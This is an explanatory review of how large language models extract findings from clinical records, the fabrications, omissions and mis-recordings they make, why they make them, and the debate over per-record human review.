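# Errors in findings extracted from clinical text by large language models, and the case for human review

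## How findings are extracted from clinical records

Clinical data extraction means reading free clinical text, like a visit note or a radiology report, and recording its findings in predefined fields, such as tumour size, smoking status and date of diagnosis. People have long done this by hand. Hospitals, registries and researchers now also use large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in response to written instructions. The models are fast and often right, but they sometimes record a finding that is not in the text, leave out one that is, or record one incorrectly. People in the field disagree about whether someone must check each record before it is used.

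### Why the findings sit in free text

Doctors mostly write up patient visits in sentences. In *Can You Trust Real-World Data Extracted by a Large Language Model (LLM)?*, Cohen (2025) describes typing nearly everything from a visit into the note as free text, including symptoms, diagnoses, medications and habits. Cohen, an oncologist at Flatiron Health, which supplies research data drawn from cancer records, estimates from the company's experience that 80% of the data in electronic records is still unstructured, meaning narrative notes, pathology reports and images. Radiologists dictate their reports. They could fill in a standard form instead, but Reichenpfader, Müller and Denecke (2024) note in *A scoping review of large language model based approaches for information extraction* that few institutions use such forms and that radiologists often resist them because the change can temporarily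 add to their workload.

Electronic records have structured fields, but hospitals designed them for billing and patient care. When several US health plans built a research database on breast cancer surgery, their administrative data could fill only 22 of its 72 fields, according to *Improving quality of breast cancer surgery*. Clinicians can also record the same fact in different ways. In *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues, 2026), a sarcoma researcher says that some clinicians paste in a picture of the genetic report, some write only the gene, and some write the gene and the mutation.

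Researchers and disease registries both need these findings as data. In *Factors Affecting Accuracy of Data Abstracted from Medical Records*, Zozus, Pieper and colleagues (2015) cite reviews of emergency medicine and nursing research in which 25% to 53% of articles relied on data that people had taken from charts. Disease registries collect every case of a condition in a region or a network of hospitals. US state and federal rules require hospitals to report cancer cases, with hundreds of variables for each. In *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction*, Fuchs, Satusky and colleagues (2026) say that abstracting each case takes several hours, and that research-ready data can take up to three years to emerge from the central state registry.

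Hospitals also have to report on the quality of their care. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the US Medicare insurance programme, requires them to extract patient-level data from charts for SEP-1, a measure of sepsis care, for discharges from January 2026. According to CMS's *FY 2028 Hospital Inpatient Quality Reporting Program Guide* (2026), the results affect a hospital's future Medicare payment. Stroke centres collect similar data for accreditation. This reporting is expensive, though the figures are old. *Healthcare-associated infections and conditions in the era of digital measurement* cites a 2013 analysis of one academic centre that spent about 1% of its net patient revenue reporting more than 120 required measures.

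Clinicians have their own uses for the data, such as finding patients who qualify for a trial. One physician working with Sivaraman and colleagues wanted to search the past scans and notes of patients with a malignant tumour for any earlier mention of it that had gone unnoticed.

### Abstraction by hand

The traditional method is manual abstraction, also called chart review. Zozus and colleagues define it as a process in which a person searches a medical record for data needed for a secondary use. Some of this work is plain copying, but much of it requires abstractors, the trained people who do it, to categorise, code, interpret, summarise and calculate. Even with electronic records, abstractors often still page through them screen by screen. In the North Carolina health system that Fuchs and colleagues studied, the median cancer patient had 202 clinical reports.

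Serious projects train and test their abstractors. In the lung cancer study reported in *Performance of a rule-based semi-automated method to optimize chart abstraction*, abstractors went through three rounds of practice on sets of 20 to 40 radiology reports and had to reach 95% concordance. Cardiac registries go further. *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (Matheson, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) describes the American College of Cardiology's registries, for which hospital abstractors answer hundreds of defined questions from the record. The registries manage disagreement by having two abstractors answer independently, reconciling the differences, and measuring inter-rater agreement, which is how often the two initially gave the same answer. Few research projects have the resources to do that for every chart, and the accuracy of ordinary abstraction is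 still disputed.

### From search patterns to prompts

Programmers have tried to automate extraction for decades. Early systems combined medical dictionaries with regular expressions, which are search patterns for text. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) judge in *Operationalizing Large Language Models for Clinical Research Data Extraction* that such rules work well on documents that follow a rigid template but poorly on others. A pattern that matches "effusion" also matches "no effusion", and a rule written for one hospital's phrasing may miss another's.

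The next generation of systems learned from examples. BERT, a language model published in 2018, represents each word differently depending on the words around it, and developers could train it further on reports that experts had labelled by hand. These models handled context much better, but each new task needed its own labelled reports and usually its own model. The approach dominated for years. When Reichenpfader and colleagues searched for studies of extraction from radiology reports in August 2023, all 34 that qualified used BERT-type models or older designs. *A Deep Learning–Enabled Workflow to Estimate Real-World Progression-Free Survival* (2025) still uses this approach, with search patterns to find phrases that suggest a cancer has progressed, then BERT-type models to work out whether the phrase concerns the patient, when the event happened and how certain the writer was.

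The change to prompting came with Agrawal, Hegselmann and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Few-Shot Clinical Information Extractors*. They gave GPT-3, a general-purpose model not trained specifically for clinical work, instructions in English, such as to list the medications in a note and say whether each was active or discontinued. They tested five such tasks. On 105 snippets of clinical notes, GPT-3 with one worked example in the prompt found medications with a recall of 0.90 (the share of the medications in the text that it extracted correctly) and a precision of 0.92 (the share of its extractions that were correct). An existing clinical language tool had a recall of 0.73 and a precision of 0.67. The code that turned the model's answer into data shrank to eight lines.

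GPT-3 and its scores are long out of date, but the method became standard. A problem that Agrawal and colleagues described in their limitations section also became common. When they asked for discontinued medications and the note had only active ones, the model tended to list the active ones anyway.

Prompting removed most of the work of adding a field. *Universal Abstraction* (Wong, Preston and colleagues, 2025) used one prompt template to extract fifteen cancer attributes without training the model on any of them. With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, this method beat the trained or rule-based systems built for each attribute by about two percentage points on average.

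### One report, step by step

The following report is invented. It is shorter than most real ones, but the pipeline treats it in the same way.

> CT chest without contrast, 14 March 2026
>
> Indication: Cough for six weeks.
>
> Comparison: CT chest, 2 September 2024.
>
> Findings: Solid nodule in the right upper lobe, 14 mm, previously 9 mm. No pleural effusion. Old healed fracture of the left sixth rib.
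>
> Impression: Growing right upper lobe nodule. PET-CT advised.

Suppose a lung clinic wants to extract six fields from every report. It first writes a schema, which is a list of the fields and the values each can take. In this example, every field also allows "not stated".

| Field | Allowed values | Correct value | Supporting words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current nodule size | Number, in millimetres | 14 | "14 mm, previously 9 mm" |
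| Nodule location | One of the five lobes of the lungs | Right upper lobe | "in the right upper lobe" |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | Present, absent | Absent | "No pleural effusion" |
| Rib fracture | Recent, old, none | Old | "Old healed fracture" |
| Date of previous chest CT | Date | 2024-09-02 | "CT chest, 2 September 2024" |
| Smoking status | Current, former, never | Not stated | None |

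Extraction needs to distinguish "absent" from "not stated". A radiologist who looks for an effusion and sees none has made a finding. But if the record of a patient with a cough and a growing nodule doesn't mention smoking, the patient may or may not have smoked. A schema that offered only "current", "former" and "never" for smoking status would leave the model no correct answer.

The next step is to write the prompt, which for this report might read: "You extract data from radiology reports. For each field below, give the value that the report supports, using only the allowed values. If the report does not settle the question, answer 'not stated'. Copy the words that support your answer." The field definitions and the report follow. Wong and colleagues' template has similar parts: a role for the model, a general account of the task, a definition of each attribute, an output format and the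 patient's text. For established registries, much of the wording already exists. Fuchs and colleagues took their variable descriptions and allowed values from the cancer registries' data dictionary and added the official coding instructions. Matheson and colleagues similarly used the cardiac registry's question definitions, and told the model to answer when confident and otherwise abstain (decline to answer).

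The model then returns its answers in a fixed format, usually JSON, a plain-text notation for named values. One of the six answers could look like this:

`{"field": "pleural_effusion", "value": "absent", "quote": "No pleural effusion."}`

Some pipelines also ask the model for a supporting quotation, which is useful when a person will look at the result. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* (Neuse, Janssen and colleagues, 2026), the model returned each value with a quotation and the identifier of the note it came from, and a reviewer could open the note at the highlighted passage with one click.

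Clean-up code, which Agrawal and colleagues called a "resolver", then applies rules to the model's output. For example, the rules turn "2 September 2024" into 2024-09-02 and "RUL" into "right upper lobe", and a value that is not on the allowed list fails. Fuchs and colleagues kept their rules deliberately narrow. They repaired date separators, a missing full stop in tumour site codes, and cases where the model had returned a code's exact definition instead of the code, and they scored any other invalid answer as wrong. Wong and colleagues' software does more, mapping values to standard medical vocabularies and merging duplicates. None of these format rules would detect the error if the model had wrongly recorded the nodule as 9 mm, because 9 mm is a valid measurement.

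Finally, the software attaches a patient identifier and a date and writes the values to a database. *Development and Validation of a Generative Artificial Intelligence-Based Pipeline* describes such a system, which works inside an existing clinical outcomes database and was tested on MRI reports. An analyst who opens the lung clinic's table a year later sees a row with the values 14, right upper lobe, absent, old, 2024-09-02, not stated. Unless the pipeline kept the quotations, the analyst can't tell from the row how well the report supported each value.

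Extracting findings from whole patient records takes extra steps, mainly because there is so much text. Fuchs and colleagues kept only five types of report, from 60 days before diagnosis to a year after it. That cut the median number of reports per patient from 202 to 39, which still came to about 36,000 tokens (the word fragments a model processes). Neuse and colleagues split the notes into chunks, ran the model on each, and merged the answers with fixed rules. They also skipped questions that earlier answers had made irrelevant, such as questions about cancer treatment for a patient with no history of cancer. For attributes that depend on a long history, Wong and colleagues had a model summarise each note first and then extracted the attributes from the summaries.

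Specifying what to extract is a good part of the work. Sivaraman and colleagues spent eight months with seven cancer research teams who were defining their own extraction tasks, and only two of the fourteen tasks were completed without significant rework. One team wanted the cancer stage from the diagnostic section of pathology reports, not from the clinical history repeated in the same reports. Telling the model this helped but didn't fully solve the problem. The clinicians knew which notes to trust but had difficulty putting that knowledge into a prompt.

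### Whether a person must check each record

Developers and researchers agree that the models make errors but disagree about what should happen between a model's output and its use. The dispute is partly about money, because validating output takes human effort, which *Benchmarking large language models for clinical data extraction from Portuguese medical notes* names as a key barrier to scale. Some developers and researchers hold that validated extraction can run without a person checking each record. Estevez, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data*, propose to validate the dataset instead, by benchmarking each variable against expert abstractors, running automated checks for contradictions and implausible values, and repeating analyses to see whether the results match those from human-abstracted data or outside standards. Cohen writes that Flatiron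 no longer releases a new machine-extracted dataset without this validation. Others hold that a person still needs to check each record. Neuse and colleagues built their workflow around clinicians who review and correct the model's values, and *AI-Assisted Clinical Data Abstraction From Electronic Health Records* presents its system as a complement to human review, not a replacement. Chen, He and colleagues take a middle position, with a workflow that sends a case to a person only when a check fails or the model's confidence is low. There are commercial interests on both sides. Flatiron supplies extracted data, while Matheson and colleagues, who found models far less accurate than abstractors, include two employees of Carta Healthcare, whose abstractors supplied the human answers. The case for dropping the record-by-record check rests on four claims: that human abstractors are no more accurate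 than the models, that software can do the checking, that human reviewers miss errors anyway, and that the remaining errors do not change results. Later sections describe the errors, their causes and how often they occur, then test these claims in turn.

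## Fabrications, omissions and mis-recorded findings

Researchers sometimes call every extraction error a hallucination, whether the model invented a finding, missed one or recorded one wrongly. It helps to distinguish these errors because reviewers find them in different ways. A reviewer can check an invented value by looking for its source in the clinical report, but has to read the whole report to notice a missing value.

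### The errors on the example report

A fabrication is a recorded value that nothing in the source text supports. If a radiology report doesn't mention smoking and a model enters "former" in the smoking field, that value is a fabrication. This is true even if the patient did once smoke, because the report was the model's only source. "Hallucination", in its strict sense, means the same thing.

An omission is a finding that is in the source text but missing from the extracted data. For example, the model omits the old fracture of the sixth rib if it records "not stated" for rib fracture. The advice to have a PET-CT is missing from the clinic's table too, but that is not an error because the schema has no field for it. Omissions are harder to define in a summary because two doctors can disagree about what it should have included.

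In a mis-recording, the model extracts a finding that is in the source text but gets its value, date, side, person or status wrong. The table gives at least one example of each. The wording marked "added" is not in the original report, and some rows need a field that the clinic's schema lacks.

| What the model gets wrong | Words in the report | Wrong record |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "No pleural effusion" | Effusion present |
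| Time | "14 mm, previously 9 mm" | Current size 9 mm |
| Time | "Old healed fracture" | Recent fracture |
| Side of the body | "right upper lobe" | Left upper lobe |
| Severity | "Small pleural effusion" (added) | Large effusion |
| Person | "Mother had lung cancer" (added) | Patient has had lung cancer |
| Status | "PET-CT advised" | PET-CT done |
| Unit | "14 mm" | 1.4, in a field that takes millimetres |
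| Format | "2 September 2024" | 2024-02-09 |

Several of these errors, like the 9 mm nodule size, would pass a format check. The date 2024-02-09 is valid even though the day and month are swapped. Software that searched the report for the word "left" would find it in the sentence about the rib.

Of the two standard scores, a fabrication lowers precision and an omission lowers recall. A mis-recording lowers both, because the extracted value is wrong and the correct one is still missing.

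Commercial AI scribes, which draft a doctor's note from a consultation, make similar mistakes, although they work from speech and not from existing notes. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) put 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three scribes. An examination found swelling and redness in one patient's inflamed knees, but in the note the patient denied both. Another note listed a grandmother's cancer as the mother's. An ECG that staff still had to arrange appeared as done. A clinician told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note had "500mg up to four times daily", half the dose.

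### Invented scores and misplaced ones

Fabrication is harder to distinguish from mis-recording when a model puts a real number in the wrong field. Zhang, Jethani and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *Evaluating Large Language Models in extracting cognitive exam dates and scores*. They ran GPT-4 in June 2023 and compared it with LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta. Both models and their scores are long out of date, but the way the researchers sorted the errors is still useful.

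LLaMA-2 and GPT-4 searched clinical notes for the results and dates of two dementia assessments, the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) and the Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR). In the notes that two experts had each reviewed, LLaMA-2 invented an MMSE score 27 times and GPT-4 did so 3 times. GPT-4's more common errors were giving the score of a different test (17 times) and giving the wrong date (19 times). LLaMA-2 made those errors 19 and 23 times, and also missed 25 scores. The comparison somewhat favours GPT-4 because the experts built the reference standard by correcting GPT-4's answers. Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) single out this bias in *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*.

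According to the experts, 608 of the 710 notes in the final analysis had no CDR score. GPT-4 correctly returned nothing for 532 of them, so it must have returned a score for the other 76. In their results section, Zhang and colleagues attribute GPT-4's low precision on the CDR to hallucination, but in their discussion they write that the model sometimes mistook other tests for the CDR. If such mistakes explain most of the 76 scores, then most of them are not strictly fabrications, because the numbers came from the notes.

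A practical way to tell a mis-recording from a fabrication is to look for the passage that the wrong value came from. If there is one, the error is a mis-recording. The distinction may not matter to a researcher who uses the data, since either way the database contains a dementia rating for a patient whose note has none. It should matter to a developer, because a clearer description of the CDR in the prompt might stop the model from confusing it with other tests, but there is less reason to expect it to stop a model from making up numbers.

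### "Absent" and "not stated"

Many schemas offer only "yes" and "no" for a finding like pleural effusion. A "no" can then mean that the radiologist looked and saw no effusion, that the radiologist didn't mention effusions, or that the radiologist reported one and the model missed it. The model's omission is therefore recorded as a negative finding, and an analyst can't tell from the table which of the three happened.

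The lack of a "not stated" option can also bias the data. If the smoking field has no such option, a model might default to "never" for patients like the one in the example, and the clinic would then overestimate how many of its patients had never smoked.

The scribes that Fox and colleagues tested had a similar problem with gaps in the audio. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and one scribe recorded a definite aspirin allergy. Aspirin is a standard early treatment for a suspected heart attack, so a false allergy record could lead a doctor to withhold it. In another consultation, the patient's name was inaudible and a scribe recorded it as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. Fox and colleagues didn't count how often the scribes correctly marked something as unknown, so these cases don't show how common the error is.

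Some developers design their systems to state when information is missing. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* (Singh, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafts discharge summaries for newborns in intensive care. When the system finds nothing for a section, even after a second search of related notes, it writes "Not documented during admission".

In some fields, a finding that the report doesn't mention can be recorded as absent. Radiologists don't list every abnormality they didn't see, so a patient whose chest CT report doesn't mention a collapsed lung almost certainly doesn't have one. A clinic can reasonably adopt this rule for some fields, but it should write the rule into the schema so that the model doesn't decide case by case. The same rule would be unsafe for smoking, allergies and family history, because the doctor may not have asked about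 them.

### What researchers count as a hallucination

Published definitions classify these errors differently. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) defines a medical hallucination as "any instance in which a model generates misleading medical content". This definition is meant to cover more than extraction, and the paper's examples include an invented drug name, a reference to a clinical trial that never took place, and a prescription for amoxicillin despite a severe penicillin allergy in the notes. When someone asks a chatbot a medical question, there may be no source text, so it makes sense to judge the answer against medical knowledge. For extraction, the definition is too broad because it groups a bad treatment recommendation with a misread date.

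Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, had two models write ward-round records for patients with acute poisoning. They avoid the word "hallucination" and use "fabrication" for content that nobody can trace to the input or that directly contradicts it. They use "inaccuracy" for errors in handling information that was in the input, such as wrong dates or misattributed laboratory values. A wrong date also contradicts the input, so it seems to fit both classes. The same seems true of one of their examples, in which a physician copied "pleural effusion" as "pericardial effusion" (fluid around the heart). They class this as an inaccuracy, though the source mentions no pericardial effusion.

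Singh and colleagues separate the two parts of that definition. They call a fact in the summary an "unsupported assertion" if it is absent from the patient's record and a "contradiction" if it conflicts with the record. A contradiction is close to a mis-recording.

The next table applies these definitions to the CT report, and to one outside case described below.

| Output | Strict term | Kim and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Singh and colleagues |
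|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking "former", report silent | Fabrication | Hallucination | Fabrication | Unsupported assertion |
| Effusion "present", report has none | Mis-recording | Hallucination | Fabrication or inaccuracy | Contradiction |
| Rib fracture "not stated" | Omission | Not clearly covered | Omission | Omission |
| Drug use copied from a false letter | No error | Arguably a hallucination | No error | No error |

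Kim and colleagues would therefore count an effusion that a model wrongly recorded as a hallucination, while Singh and colleagues would count it only as a contradiction of the report. Anyone comparing "hallucination rates" from two papers first needs to check how each paper defines the term.

In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) asked ten physicians to comment on summaries that an AI tool had made from patients' notes. One physician wrote that the cardiology note had "severe" aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, but the summary listed it as moderate. The researchers' own account of the case can be read as the reverse, with the summary changing "moderate" to "severe". The physician's comment is the more direct evidence, and according to it the summary understated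 the disease.

Kahl and colleagues counted this error under "hallucination or erroneous information". The stenosis was in the note but the tool got its severity wrong, so this isn't a hallucination in the strict sense. The same comment mentions earlier heart ultrasound reports. If one of those had graded the stenosis as moderate, the tool may instead have copied an old grade correctly and presented it as current. The summary alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

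Timing errors are generally easy to miss. If a doctor writes "pneumonia in 2019" and the model lists pneumonia as a current illness, a reviewer who only checks whether the note mentions pneumonia will find that it does. Kim and colleagues count misrepresented timing as a hallucination, while Zhu and colleagues could classify it as an inaccuracy or a fabrication. Whether the output is wrong at all depends on how the field is defined. If the field asks whether the patient has ever had pneumonia, "yes" is correct.

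### Conclusions the note doesn't contain

It is harder to classify a conclusion that most doctors would draw from a note but that isn't written there. The nodule in the example is solid and grew from 9 mm to 14 mm in 18 months. A doctor would worry about lung cancer, but the radiologist didn't mention it. If the clinic had a field for suspected cancer, it isn't obvious whether "yes" would be a fabrication.

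The measured hallucination rate depends heavily on whether clinical inferences count as errors. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) compares two ways of scoring the same AI-written consultation notes. When the automated scorer treated clinical inferences as unsupported, the mean hallucination rate was 35.2%. When it accepted reasonable inferences, the rate fell to 9.1%. Human annotators found a rate of 10.4%. The paper favours the more lenient rule, and the human figure supports that choice, at least for drafting notes. However, the paper comes from a vendor's research team, as Fox and colleagues point out, and vendors benefit from a lower rate.

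The disputed items were quite different from each other. In one, the patient "gets breathless when climbing stairs" and the note had "dyspnea on exertion", the medical term for this. In another, the patient had heartburn and regurgitation and the note had a diagnosis of acid reflux disease, which is likely, though other conditions can cause heartburn. In a third, the plan included an HbA1c test, which measures average blood sugar, because the patient had classic symptoms of diabetes. A doctor reviewing a draft can accept or delete that suggestion, but in a research database it would be a record of a test that perhaps nobody ordered.

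Extraction seems to need a stricter rule, which counts a value as supported only if it must be true whenever the text is true. Medical translations and simple arithmetic, such as the 5 mm of growth in the example nodule, meet this rule. The reflux diagnosis and the suspected cancer do not.

Under the same distinction, one example that Kim and colleagues count as a hallucination is not one. A patient denied having edema (swelling caused by fluid), which a model summarized as denying leg swelling. They count this as a hallucination because edema can occur anywhere in the body, but a patient who has no edema anywhere has none in her legs. If she had reported edema, "leg swelling" would have been a guess about where it was.

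A good objection to so strict a line is that human abstractors interpret records all the time, and many registry fields can't be filled in any other way. Schema designers can allow for this by listing the inferences they accept for each field. Otherwise, the model and the reviewer may apply different rules, and the reviewer will count the resulting disagreements as model errors.

### Faithful and true

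An extraction is faithful if it matches the source text, and true if it describes the patient correctly. A faithful extraction is usually also true, but it is false when the note is wrong about the finding.

Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, reports that Rebecca Green agreed to let a urologist use an AI scribe. After surgery for kidney stones, she read the urologist's letter to her family doctor. According to the letter, she was microdosing psychedelic mushrooms, which might explain earlier bleeding around her kidney. She had never taken them. The urologist apologised and corrected the letter but couldn't establish exactly how the claim got there, though it seemed to come from an error in dictation or transcription.

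Suppose a hospital had run an extraction model on that letter before the correction, with a field for drug use. Judged against the text, the right answer would have been "yes", with the sentence about mushrooms as the supporting quotation. The record would have matched the letter but been wrong about Green. A person who checked it against the letter would have approved it, so record-by-record review misses this kind of error unless the reviewer looks at other documents or asks the patient. A model that entered "no" would have been right about Green, but its answer would still have been an extraction error because nothing in the letter supported it.

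Clinical notes contained false information before AI was used to write them. Zhu and colleagues found physicians' records that listed blood pressure drugs the patients had never received. AI scribes now add further errors. Fox and colleagues found at least one verified error in 177 of 565 scribe notes (31.3%). They used mock and scripted consultations and gave the scribes no patient records, so the rate may differ in ordinary practice. Some notes of telephone consultations included findings from a physical examination, which is impossible by telephone. A model that later extracted findings from such a note could not detect the error.

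AI scribes are also becoming common. In a November 2025 survey by the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners, which Gefen cites, 40% of respondents used them regularly, up from 22% in August 2024. Other models will therefore write more of the text that hospitals feed to extraction models.

### Which errors are most common

Most of the evidence on the mix of errors comes from summaries and drafted notes, where omissions usually outnumber inventions. The physicians working with Kahl and colleagues left written comments on 147 summaries, and the researchers coded 46 comments as missing information and 5 as hallucinated or erroneous information. The physicians were not conducting a systematic audit, so the comments reflect what they happened to notice. If anything, this should undercount omissions relative to hallucinations, since, as Kahl and colleagues observe, missing information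 is harder to detect. But the tool ran on the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and could handle only 8,192 tokens of input and output combined, so some of the missing information may have been in notes that never reached the model. Newer models can read far more.

Zhu and colleagues found the same order of frequency with much newer models. In 256 poisoning cases, GPT-5.1's records averaged 1.45 omissions, 0.62 inaccuracies and 0.24 fabrications. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's records averaged 1.62, 0.68 and 0.26. The physicians' records had fewer omissions (0.68) but about as many fabrications (0.28). About one in ten of the models' errors was a fabrication, even though the study counted contradictions as fabrications.

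Fox and colleagues found a different mix of errors. Of their 618 verified findings, 33.5% were wrong output, 29.3% were additions and 23.1% were omissions. In the earlier scribe audits they use for comparison, omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors. They think differences in how strictly reviewers count errors could explain a gap that large. Their own reviewers were two AI models instructed to reject any finding they reasonably could, and these rejected some omissions because the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note.

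Extraction may not have the same mix of errors. A summary has to leave things out, and a model may leave out the wrong ones. An extraction model has to answer every field, so it has fewer chances to skip a finding and more chances to make up a value that the note doesn't contain. Zhang and colleagues offer some direct evidence, though it is from 2023. Their experts judged GPT-4's MMSE answers correct in 96.5% of notes but complete in only 85.0%, which again suggests that omissions were the bigger problem. But when the researchers scored the same answers by exact match, which required both the score and the date to be right, precision (83.8%) and recall (83.7%) were almost equal.

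## Why models record what the text does not support

The prompt for the invented CT report told the model to answer "not stated" if the report didn't settle a question. A model that enters "former" for smoking status has therefore made up an answer when it could have entered "not stated". Models do this partly because of how developers train and grade them, and partly because of choices the clinic makes, such as how it writes the schema, which notes it supplies and whether it asks the model to reason before answering.

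### Grading that rewards a guess

Developers train a language model in two broad stages, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that both lead to made-up answers. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. Kalai and colleagues prove that this produces errors even if every document is accurate. Their proof compares writing a statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. A model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its error rate on the judging task. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, are impossible to judge because they follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

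This matters less for extraction, because the model doesn't need to remember a finding that is in the report. The argument about the second stage is more relevant. In that stage, developers train the model further to make its answers useful and correct. They compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

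Suppose a benchmark question asks about a patient's smoking history, and the model's best guess has a 40% chance of being right. Its expected score depends on what a wrong answer costs:

| Points for a wrong answer | Expected score for guessing | Score for "I don't know" | Guessing pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0% |
| −1 | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 | 0 | 50% |
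| −3 | 0.4 − 1.8 = −1.4 | 0 | 75% |

If a wrong answer loses L points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). With no penalty, a guess never scores worse than "I don't know", so developers who aim for a high score will tend to produce models that guess. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question.

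A good extraction test avoids this problem by giving credit for "not stated" when the report doesn't give a value. But the problem returns if a developer scores only the fields that experts could fill in, because "not stated" is then never the right answer. In any case, most clinics use general-purpose models, which their developers have already trained and selected on other tests.

The evidence that grading causes the guessing is mostly indirect. A follow-up study, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested a simple remedy on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained if its answers were inconsistent. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, so a developer who chose between the two versions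 on accuracy alone would reject the more reliable one. When the question stated a penalty of three or nine points for a wrong answer, all four models scored below zero without the remedy and would have done better by never answering. This shows that the models were overconfident, but not that benchmarks caused the overconfidence. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, says that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations but do encourage guessing.

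### Fields that require a value

A clinic can unintentionally force a model to guess if its schema requires a value for every field and has no "not stated" option. *PhantomFill* (2026) isolates this effect, though not on clinical text, by asking models for information that the input didn't contain and changing only the output format. Models could answer in prose, in JSON with an option for missing evidence, or in JSON with required fields and no such option. In the last format, nine open models made up answers in 60% to 100% of trials, and Claude Sonnet did so in 90%. Written instructions were not a reliable fix, because they had no effect on four of the six models tested while the field remained required.

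Some developers ask for this behaviour. The prompt in *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extracting data from images, instructs models to fill a required field even when the information is missing, using the schema's default or, if there is none, the first value on the allowed list. This keeps the format valid. But the lung clinic's list for smoking status begins with "current", so without a "not stated" option, a model following this rule would record patients as current smokers whenever their reports didn't mention smoking.

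Model providers also offer strict output modes, which force the answer into the schema. *ExtractBench* (2026) compared these with ordinary prompting on non-clinical documents, such as company filings, and found that strict modes could lower accuracy even when the output was valid. With ordinary prompting, a model that had difficulty with part of a schema could skip fields or leave them empty. An empty field may be an omission, but a reviewer can see it.

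A model with a "not stated" option no longer has to guess, but it may still do so. *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (2026) tested this by asking an LLM how events in clinical notes were related in time and allowing it to abstain. When the researchers removed the relevant evidence from 1,000 notes, the model abstained every time. When they hid only the words that indicated timing, it answered in 33% of cases, and slightly under half of those answers were correct. Partial evidence therefore seems to be more of a problem than no evidence. In the CT report, "compared with the previous CT" with no date might similarly lead a model to supply one.

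The same model was also too cautious with unaltered notes, answering only 70% of them, with an accuracy of 66%. A BERT model trained to recognise missing evidence answered 99% of unaltered notes and abstained on 99% of altered ones. Training for a specific task can apparently prevent most of this guessing, but it requires the labelling work that prompting avoids.

Models also confuse "not stated" with "no". Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, wrote three prompts that asked for the same 17 fields, each with the values "yes", "no" and "not documented", and ran them on hospital discharge summaries. With the smaller of two GPT-5.4 models, the three prompts often gave different answers for the same note:

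| Answers from two prompts | Share of all disagreements |
|---|---|
| "No" and "not documented" | 68.6% |
| "Yes" and "not documented" | 29.4% |
| "Yes" and "no" | 1.9% |

The prompts rarely led to opposite answers, and most disagreements were about whether the note ruled something out or didn't mention it. Disagreements between "yes" and "not documented" are more worrying, because the same text yielded a finding with one prompt and no mention of it with another. One of the two answers must be a fabrication, an omission or a mis-recording. Murin had no reference standard, so the study can't show which.

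Using the larger model didn't solve the problem. Murin measured agreement between prompts with kappa, a score that corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. The median was 0.69 for the smaller model and 0.68 for the larger one. When Murin merged "no" with "not documented", the medians were 0.81 and 0.91. The larger model was therefore more consistent about whether a finding was present, but not about whether the text recorded it as absent or didn't mention it. Clearer wording may help. An automated rewrite of one prompt cut the disagreements it targeted from 547 to 75, though agreement between prompts doesn't guarantee that the answers are right.

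### Passages the model never sees

Patient records are long, so many systems first search the record and give the model only the passages that seem relevant, a step called retrieval. If retrieval misses the only note that mentions smoking, "not stated" is faithful to the text the model received, but the finding is still missing from the patient's data. If it returns the lung patient's 2024 scan but not the 2026 one, the model will record the nodule as 9 mm. Retrieval failures can also lead to fabrications because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, ordinary grading still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing conclusive.

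Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor*, argue that missed information will hold back clinical AI tools more than invented information. They mostly discuss tools that summarise records, answer questions or draft notes, but their argument also applies to extraction. A complete check for missing findings requires reading the whole record, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. Clinicians may not be looking for these gaps. The lead author had interviewed eight clinicians, all of whom raised hallucinations as a concern, but none had thought seriously about missing information until asked.

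Roberts and colleagues also expect search technology to improve more slowly than language models. They cite a 2020 competition to search for COVID-19 information, in which a basic system from the 1960s won the first round. But by the third round, developers had data to tune their systems, and modern methods were clearly better. That suggests a hospital could improve its own search by tuning it, although it would need people to label which notes are relevant.

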